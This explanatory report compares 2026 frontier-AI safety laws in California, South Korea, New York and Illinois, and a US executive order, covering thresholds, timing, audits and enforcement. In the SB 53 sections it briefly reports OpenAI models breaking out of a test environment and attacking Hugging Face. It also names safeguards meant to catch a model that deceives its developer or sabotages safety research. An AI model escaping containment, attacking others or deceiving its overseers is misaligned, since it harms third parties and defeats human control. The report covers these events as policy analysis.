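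A company can also make money from a model without deploying it. If the start-up uses its model to write an ordinary accounting program, customers receive the program but not the model, so SB 53 does not require a transparency report. Under the European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product can count as placing the model on the market.

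The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. The report need not mention catastrophic risk. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Any developer can include this information in a system card, the technical document companies commonly publish with a new model.

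A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The Act doesn't define this term either, but it requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial enough. One company could use a rise in test scores, and another could use an amount of additional compute. Large developers therefore help decide when they must report. Smaller frontier developers have no framework and no stated test to apply.

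### What SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 does not require a developer to get the state's approval before it trains, uses or releases a model. It also does not require a report before training.

| Stage | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security measures, safety protocol, shutdown capability | No duty specific to the planned run |
| During training | Continued compliance with the protocol | Whistleblower protection; large developers must follow their frameworks |
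| Internal use | Risk assessment and safeguards first; no use if the risk is unreasonable | Large developers follow their frameworks and send summaries to the state |
| Release | The same assessment; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Transparency report before or at deployment |
| Yearly checks | Independent audit from 2026 | Large developers review their own frameworks |

Like SB 53, SB 1047 would not have made training depend on the state's approval of the developer's protocol. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a developer that finds such a risk can still use or release the model if it follows its framework and makes the required disclosures.

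SB 53 also doesn't require developers to have a shutdown capability. The committee's July amendments would have made them disclose whether they had one, but the enacted text doesn't include this. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom has since signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents.

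Newsom signed two further AI bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. It is unconfirmed whether either changes the timing of a duty. The deadlines described here are those of SB 53 as enacted in 2025.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

When the Legislature passed SB 53, it noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The Act made having and following one compulsory. For example, OpenAI responded with its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which also addresses the EU code.

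A public dispute over compliance began within six weeks of the Act taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In the system card, OpenAI treated it as the company's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks, requires certain safeguards for models rated High.

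The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said the model had not shown this ability in tests, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

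The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation would help it more against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of violating its framework. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest misreading could defeat the first charge. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption, so a court could find a violation even if it decided that OpenAI had sincerely misread its own document. But the court would first have to decide what the document required, which is difficult to prove when the framework is ambiguous. The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of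 their own safety commitments* that companies write the standards by which others judge them.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

### A promise to stop development

The Preparedness Framework became an issue again in July, after OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Several experts argued that the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. One of the experts, the founder of the Midas Project, acknowledged that the level's vague definition left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer specific questions about whether the models had reached it.

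SB 53 doesn't require any developer to stop training a dangerous model, but if a large developer promises to do so in its frontier AI framework, the Act requires it to keep the promise. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) omits this duty when it describes the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement. OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness Framework is separate from the framework it published for SB 53. If a court rejected that argument, California could seek a penalty for a failure to pause development, even though no legislator voted for a duty to pause.

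### Action by the Attorney General

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. By the end of September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. He said developers must prevent cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service", according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that he was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

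On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims under public nuisance and the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, but doesn't mention SB 53. The suit also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

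These older laws allow the state to challenge how a company tested an unreleased model, whatever the company promised in its framework. SB 53 allows for such cases by expressly preserving duties and remedies under other laws. But a nuisance suit gives a developer much less advance guidance on what it must do during testing, and in this case it came four months after the attack. In response to the subpoena, OpenAI told CBS News that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings. Bonta's office said in November that the company still hadn't answered detailed questions.

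SB 53 requires two annual state reports from 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will report on critical safety incidents and the Attorney General on whistleblower disclosures, both in anonymised form. The Act doesn't require either report to cover the summaries of risk from internal use.

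## South Korea's compute threshold for safety duties, from January 2026

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, three weeks after SB 53. It uses the same figure of 10^26 operations but requires more of developers. The Act directly requires developers of the most advanced AI to identify, assess and reduce its risks, and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Developers can release the AI before making that submission. Under the ministry's guidance, the first one is due three months after the developer determines that the Act's safety duty covers its AI, which can fall before or after release.

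### Three separate tracks

Most of the Act promotes the AI industry. Its main duties for companies fall into three groups, set out in separate articles (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

| Articles | Which AI | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 31, transparency | Generative AI and high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that a product uses such AI, and label generated output |
| 32, safety | AI trained with at least 10^26 operations that meets two further conditions | Reduce risks throughout the life cycle, manage incidents, submit results to the ministry |
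| 33 to 35, high-impact AI | AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in fields such as energy, healthcare, hiring and lending | Check before offering a product whether it is high-impact; if so, manage its risks, explain its results and keep it under human supervision |

Whether Article 32 applies depends on how a company built the AI, while Articles 33 to 35, which cover high-impact AI, apply based on how people use it. A program that ranks job applicants can be high-impact even if training it took very little compute, and a frontier chatbot can fall under Article 32 even if nobody uses it in any of the listed fields. Lawyers often call AI covered by Article 32 "high-performance", which is easy to confuse with "high-impact".

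### The threshold and its two companions

The detailed conditions are in the Act's enforcement decree. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's summary, Article 32 covers AI that meets all of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total.
- It applies cutting-edge technology.
- It is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights.

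In *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), the software industry association BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, gives a slightly wider third condition that also mentions human life and physical safety. The difference probably matters little, since a model that endangers many lives also threatens fundamental rights.

Some accounts get the threshold wrong. Andrew Eichen's detailed article on the ministry's guidance, written for the privacy association IAPP, gives it in operations per second, but the decree counts a cumulative total. A computer that performed 10^26 operations a second would be 2.5 million times as fast as the cluster in the earlier examples and would finish the start-up's training run in 1.2 seconds.

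Another common mistake is to treat compute as the only condition. BSA does this at one point, although it lists all three conditions elsewhere in the same document.

Companies have complained that a model above 10^26 isn't necessarily dangerous. The ministry replies that compute is one factor in its judgment, not an absolute standard, according to ZDNet Korea's article on the Act's first day, *"규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날* (2026). The third condition partly answers the complaint, since it excludes a huge model that poses no broad risk. But the scope is harder to predict as a result, because "cutting-edge" and "widespread and significant" have no numerical thresholds. The law also doesn't cover a dangerous model trained on less compute, because a model has to meet all the conditions, whereas the European Commission can designate such a model itself.

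None of the conditions concerns revenue, so the start-up has the same duties as a giant company.

### What a covered developer must do

Article 32 requires the developer to manage risks over the whole life cycle and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. On the day the Act took effect, the ministry published a guideline on how to do this. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI* describes it as a reference document that the ministry may revise.

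In Eichen's account of the guidance, the developer looks for risks such as bias, security flaws and misuse, using research, past incidents and red-team tests. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then assesses how severe and how likely each risk is. Riskier cases need approval at a higher level in the company. The developer then adds safeguards, repeats the assessment to check that they work, and updates its assessments every quarter.

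These duties normally fall on the company that trained the AI. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's AI can take them on, and one of the examples in the guidance is retraining a third or more of the parameters. The European Commission also uses a third, but a third of the original *compute*, and the two tests can give very different results. Suppose a company fine-tunes all 500 billion parameters of the model in the first section on one billion tokens:

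6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 3 × 10^21 FLOP

That is 1/40,000 of the compute used for the original model, far below the EU's threshold. But the company has retrained every parameter, so it could count as a developer in Korea.

In August 2026 the ministry consulted on a notice that would make such rules binding. Under the draft, all training-related computation counts towards the threshold, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but companies may exclude computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. A company that took a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 1.5 × 10^25 of its own would pass the 10^26 threshold. If the resulting model met the other conditions, the company would have every duty under Article 32 and the original developer would have none.

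BSA objects that the modifier knows least about how the model was built, and wants the modifier's duties limited to the risks its own changes create. The objection is reasonable for records of the original training, which the modifier may never see, but less convincing for testing, because the modifier has the finished model and can measure what it does.

The draft also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which match those Eichen found in the January guidance. The developer must report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, describe its initial response within seven days of that report, and explain the cause, the harm and its plan to prevent a recurrence within 15 days of the same report. BSA complains that "aware" could mean a first suspicion or a confirmed finding, which is a problem when the deadline is 24 hours. Whether the ministry has adopted the notice is unconfirmed.

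### Before or after launch

ZDNet Korea reported that developers' duties start at the development stage. The phrase "life cycle" supports this, and so does the draft notice. According to the Korean version of BSA's comments, the draft's definition of risk expressly extends across the whole life cycle. The English version of the comments omits that phrase.

The conditions for coverage suggest that the duties start later. On 1 March, when the start-up begins training, it has used no compute, so it has no covered AI, however large a run it plans. SB 53 would already count it as a frontier developer. BSA quotes the second condition as applying to AI "constructed and operated" with the most advanced technology, and a half-trained model is not really in operation. The Act also defines an AI developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI, and the start-up doesn't do both until November.

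Article 33 requires companies to check whether their AI is high-impact before they provide it, as the lawyer 이근우 (2026) explains in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a column on high-impact AI. Article 32 has no such wording, although legislators could have included it to create a similar checkpoint for frontier models.

These provisions are consistent if the duty begins once the AI meets the conditions, but the assessment must then cover the earlier design and training stages. A developer that ignored risks until launch would have trouble producing such an assessment, though the ministry would find it hard to prove a breach while the training run was still below 10^26. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises companies to assess compliance before launch, which is prudent whichever reading is right.

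The date of the first submission depends on when the three months begin. According to Eichen, they begin when somebody determines that the AI meets the criteria, and he mentions no deadline for making that determination. Suppose the start-up releases its model in Korea on 2 November 2026. It could plausibly choose any of these dates:

| When the start-up determines that its AI is covered | First submission due |
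|---|---|
| 30 March, when training passes 10^26 operations | 30 June 2026 |
| 15 September, when tests show a widespread risk | 15 December 2026 |
| 2 November, when it first provides the model | 2 February 2027 |

The ministry would receive the results four months before release if the developer submitted them on the first date, but three months after release if it submitted them on the last. After the first submission, the developer has one month to file again if a modification raises the risk or if the developer discovers a new risk.

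A company that never provides AI to anyone seems to fall outside Article 32. It is less clear whether the article covers a stronger model that a company keeps for its own staff while selling another model in Korea. The company is an AI developer because of the model it sells, and it is arguably "operating" the stronger one. The ministry could argue that this is enough for Article 32 to apply to the stronger model, though the company could reply that the definition covers only the AI it provides.

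### Whether any existing model is covered

On 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, the ministry's head of AI policy, Kim Kyung-man, told reporters that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria. He described the duty as preparation for much more powerful future systems, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026).

Other reports of the government's position differ. 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 'AI 기본법' 전면 시행* quotes it as saying that no model in the world reaches the standard, while ZDNet Korea's first-day article mentions only Korean models. Kim's version is the easiest to defend, because a model above 10^26 can still fail one of the other conditions. If the ministry meant that nobody had trained a model with that much compute, the claim now looks out of date, because OpenAI's framework for SB 53, a law with the same threshold, suggests that the company had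 at least begun to train such a model by May.

The leading models are also cutting-edge almost by definition. To keep them all outside Article 32, the ministry would have to rely mainly on the third condition and argue that none of them is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on people's rights.

### Suspended fines and remaining powers

The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about 21,000 dollars. According to the law firm Cooley, a company can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative (which large foreign companies need), disobeying a corrective order, or refusing an inspection. Cooley doesn't list a breach of Article 32, so a developer that skipped its risk assessment would risk a fine only if the ministry ordered it to do the assessment and it still refused.

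The fine is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety matters far more, but it has little effect on a model that isn't yet available.

The duties have applied since January, but the ministry has suspended fines and investigations for "at least" one year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest, and has set no end date. According to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박* (2026), the ministry made exceptions for cases such as deaths and serious human-rights violations when it announced the scheme. During the suspension, a help desk gives companies confidential advice. 이근우 warns companies that the government has postponed only the sanctions.

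Lawyers disagree about whether the ministry can still issue corrective orders during the suspension. Eichen writes that it can, while Shin & Kim include these orders in the suspension. The two views may be compatible. The Act still gives the ministry this power, but under Article 40, which deals with investigations, and the ministry has said it will investigate only in exceptional cases. Without an investigation, it is unlikely to have the facts it needs for an order.

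### Amendments and the review of Article 32

The National Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. Part of the amendment applied from 22 January 2026 and the rest was due to follow on 21 July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes changes concerning the national AI strategy council, support for specialists, public-sector use of AI and people who have difficulty using AI, but none to the safety duties for frontier models.

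Legislators filed nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). A bill led by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Depending on its final wording, it could cover dangerous models below the 10^26 threshold. Another, led by Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance. All nine bills were pending in early August, and it is unconfirmed whether any has passed since.

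A working group that the ministry launched in March is reviewing the whole Act. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion and who should bear the duties. BSA wanted the ministry to postpone the binding notice until the group finishes. That would spare companies from preparing twice but leave the incident deadlines in non-binding guidance for longer. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the American think tank ITIF, 김세진 and 호단 오마르 (2025) object more broadly that compute thresholds and similar reporting rules add paperwork more than accountability. The objection has some force here, since the company decides when its three months begin and faces no direct fine for a poor assessment.

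The ministry is also revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, with an internal target of January 2027, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026). Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the newspaper that Korea is in no position to slow down AI development. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (김, 2026) reports that in November a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee was still criticising the Act for leaving it unclear who has which duties.

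### The claim to be first

Korean newspapers call the Act a world first. 경향신문 explains that the EU was the first to enact a comprehensive AI law, but Korea was the first to bring one fully into force. The claim is fair if it refers to the whole range of AI rules, because the EU has been phasing in its Act.

South Korea's safety duties for frontier AI were not the first. When they took effect in January 2026, California's SB 53 was already in force, and so were the EU's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which apply to models trained with a tenth of the compute that Korea's threshold requires. Korea does appear to be the first single country to put a general duty to reduce frontier AI risks into its own national legislation, but the ministry said in January that the duty applied to no existing model.

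## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, 2026

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have forbidden companies to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten Act drops this prohibition and copies most of California's SB 53. It and Illinois's SB 315 will both take effect on 1 January 2027.

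Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 both require a large frontier developer to register with the state before it develops a frontier model there, and SB 315 also requires it to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

### The bill that passed in June 2025

The first text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. Before deploying one, a company had to:

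- implement a written safety and security protocol, publish it (with redactions if necessary), and send a copy to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division
- put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from crimes a model committed on its own
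- record its tests, where reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them

If deployment would still create an unreasonable risk, the company could not deploy the model.

The bill's definition of "deploy" included a developer's own use of a model, so its bar on certain risky deployments was broader than the bar on releases that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described. The exceptions were for training or developing that model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. Staff who used a finished model to write code for its successor would probably have been deploying it, since the exceptions covered evaluating other models but not developing them.

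Suppose the start-up from the earlier examples follows the same schedule in 2027, with training in March, in-house use over the summer and release in November. At $2 per chip-hour, its training run would cost about $167 million, enough for the first text of New York's bill to cover it. The start-up would have needed its protocol and safeguards before the summer. New York's bill required nothing before training, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a protocol by then.

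### Why the governor had it rewritten

Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted New York to match California, and said the law created "a unified benchmark" among leading tech states (GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*). She proposed the changes after the technology industry lobbied against the bill, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025).

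The complaint about vagueness has some merit. The bill didn't define an "unreasonable" risk, and a company that misjudged one faced a penalty of up to $10 million. But lawmakers could have defined the term and kept the prohibition. The replacement also contains vague terms, such as "extensively" in its rule on internal use.

The bill's sponsors, led in the Senate by Andrew Gounardes, ended up with a disclosure law. According to the findings at the start of the replacement, major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information, so the legislature wanted standard, compulsory disclosures. This is a good argument for transparency, but it doesn't explain why a company should be free to deploy a model it knows is unreasonably dangerous.

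The compromise didn't satisfy opponents of state regulation. The R Street Institute put RAISE on its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of state policies it objects to. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the Trump administration named the Act among the "woke" state laws it wanted Congress to override.

| | Text passed in June 2025 | Replacement signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute | Have trained or begun to train a frontier model; more duties above $500 million in revenue |
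| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| "Deploy" | Includes most use by the developer itself | Covers only access for third parties |
| Due before deployment | Protocol, safeguards and test records | Transparency report, which can also appear at the same time |
| Unreasonable risk | No deployment | No prohibition |
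| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

The prohibition in the RAISE Act's first text may have been in force for eight days, on a literal count. That text was due to take effect on the 90th day after enactment. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so the 90th day was 19 March 2026. She signed the replacement on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

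Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls New York's framework and transparency-report duties identical to California's, but the framework duties are worded slightly differently. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them. A vague framework might therefore meet California's requirement but not New York's. New York's Act also lacks the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, which are among the few parts of that law that apply from the first day of training.

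### The statement required before development

Under section 1428 of the replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The developer must also pay its share of the cost of administering the Act.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue plans to start its first frontier training run in a New York data centre on 1 March 2027. Developing a model naturally includes training it, so the company must file by that day, even if it does not intend to release the model.

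The statement gives:

- the company's name and any other names it does business under
- its main address and its offices in New York
- its owners
- three people whom the authorities can contact

A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. The Act doesn't require the statement to mention the planned model, its training compute, its test results or the security of its weights.

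The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model's ownership changes. It doesn't have to file again for each training run, so a company that registers in December 2026 could start ten runs over the next two years without telling the state about any of them. The notices under Executive Order 14110 and Article 52 of the EU AI Act contain much more useful information about the training run.

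The Act also doesn't let the state reject a complete and truthful registration statement because a model is dangerous, so registration is not a licence. After notice and a hearing, a company that fails to file can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any costs it owes. A year's delay would cost $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to have this duty. The Attorney General might also seek up to $1 million, because a large developer can be liable for failing to "transmit" a required document.

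A company's share of the administrative costs could exceed the daily penalties. New York has budgeted $10.4 million for implementing the Act, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua. If the state recovered all of it equally from eight companies, each would pay $1.3 million. The Act calls for "pro rata" shares but doesn't say how to calculate them.

### The new office and its powers

These statements go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In September 2026 Hochul appointed its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*).

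DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

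The department has issued guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for summaries of risk from internal use, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Whether DIGIT has adopted any formal regulations is unconfirmed.

DIGIT has more control over these summaries than California's Office of Emergency Services. A Californian developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by informing the state, but in New York DIGIT has to agree to the change. If a company proposed a single summary each year, DIGIT could refuse, and the three-month schedule would stay in force. This provision doesn't let DIGIT demand more frequent summaries or one before each new model reaches the company's staff.

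DIGIT might be able to require notice of a planned training run under section 1429, which lets it adopt rules to implement the Act and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The section's non-exhaustive list of examples includes information after an incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office, but not notice of a planned training run. A developer could object that the power to "consider" a requirement is not a power to impose one, although DIGIT could reply that the words would then have little purpose in a section about making rules.

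### Smaller developers

As in California, frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but section 1427 allows the Attorney General to seek penalties only from large developers.

New York created this gap when it rewrote the Act. The original text identified companies by their spending on compute and would have exposed the start-up to a penalty of up to $10 million. The change particularly helps laboratories that have raised large sums from investors but don't yet sell much. The Attorney General can still use other laws against them, because the Act expressly preserves other legal duties and remedies.

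### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Act uses the same core template as the California and New York laws. Illinois also copied New York's disclosure statement requirement, including the ban on developing a model without one, but requires annual renewal. It also copied an apparent drafting slip, since both Acts' penalty clauses refer to a "large frontier model", which neither Act defines.

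The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives these starting points:

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois, from 1 January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | From 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency report | All, with more detail from large ones | Before or at deployment; the starting year is disputed |
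| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state agrees to |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Large frontier developers | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later |

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that transparency reporting under SB 315 starts in 2028. The Act gives that date for frameworks and audits, but not for transparency reports, so the better reading is that reports are due from 2027. Large developers would then have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028, but in practice they can use the frameworks they need for California and New York.

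Illinois's SB 315 is also less clear about when a company becomes a frontier developer. California and New York count the operations that a company "intends to use", but Illinois omits those words. A company can therefore argue more strongly that SB 315 doesn't cover it until its training run passes 10^26 operations, although the reference to someone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model suggests coverage from the start of training.

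SB 315 doesn't require a safety assessment or the state's approval before deployment, and it doesn't prohibit a dangerous release. If a large developer commits to safety checks in its own framework, Illinois can penalise it from 2028 for skipping them.

### The annual audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on companies' own documents to independent verification. The auditor must check whether the company has complied with section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*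 overstates these duties by calling the audits safety audits of frontier models.

If a company's framework promised a cyber evaluation before staff got access to a model, the auditor would check whether the company ran the evaluation in time, but wouldn't have to repeat it or decide whether the model was safe. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it.

Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read it on site and can restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

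The Act doesn't say why the audit is annual, but a yearly schedule suits an audit of how a company behaves over time. Duties such as protecting unreleased weights continue between releases. A developer may also have several models at different stages at once, and may update each many times a year. An audit before every release would be expensive and would miss any model the company kept in-house, which an annual audit can cover.

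The disadvantage is delay. Suppose a large developer hires its auditor every November. Its staff start using a new model in January 2029, customers get it in April, and a successor replaces it in September. In November, ten months after internal use began, the auditor first looks at how the company handled the model. If the auditor delivers the report in February 2030, the public may not see it until March, six months after the successor replaced the model.

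The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028, so an audit that month would have almost no record of compliance with the Illinois framework rules to examine. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company that hired one in December 2028 could publish its first report well into 2029.

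## Federal policy in the United States in 2026

On 2 June 2026, a month before Illinois enacted SB 315, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit their most capable models for voluntary government testing before release. Congress had considered binding rules but passed none by 4 December, so American developers' binding duties on frontier AI still come from the states.

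### Access before "trusted partners"

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks. One was to create a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at hacking and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination.

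The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also sets no compute threshold, so a developer can't tell from its training plans whether its model is covered, but it can ask the government while the model is still under development.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Developers can also help choose "trusted partners" who also get early access, mainly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

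CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* both put the 30 days before public release, but the order puts them earlier, before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners".

Suppose the developer in the SB 53 example gives the 20 banks access on 1 October and releases the model to the public on 2 November. Under the order, the government could have access from 1 September. If the period were counted back from public release, it would start on 3 October, two days after the banks get the model. SB 53 would also require the developer's transparency report by 1 October, when the banks get access.

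The 30 days are counted back from a model's release, so they never begin for a model that a company keeps for its own staff. The order doesn't provide for access during internal use. It also doesn't provide for notice of a training run, which Executive Order 14110 had required.

An earlier draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in late May because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. The signed version states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

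Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review and that the order gave no clear guidance on dealing with threats the tests revealed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government hasn't relied on voluntary cooperation alone.

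### The unpublished framework

The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August and discussed it with companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those that reviewed it. Google and Meta were also invited, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests*.

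The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the White House didn't disclose the thresholds, the covered models or the trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It is unconfirmed whether the White House has published it since, or whether every invited company takes part.

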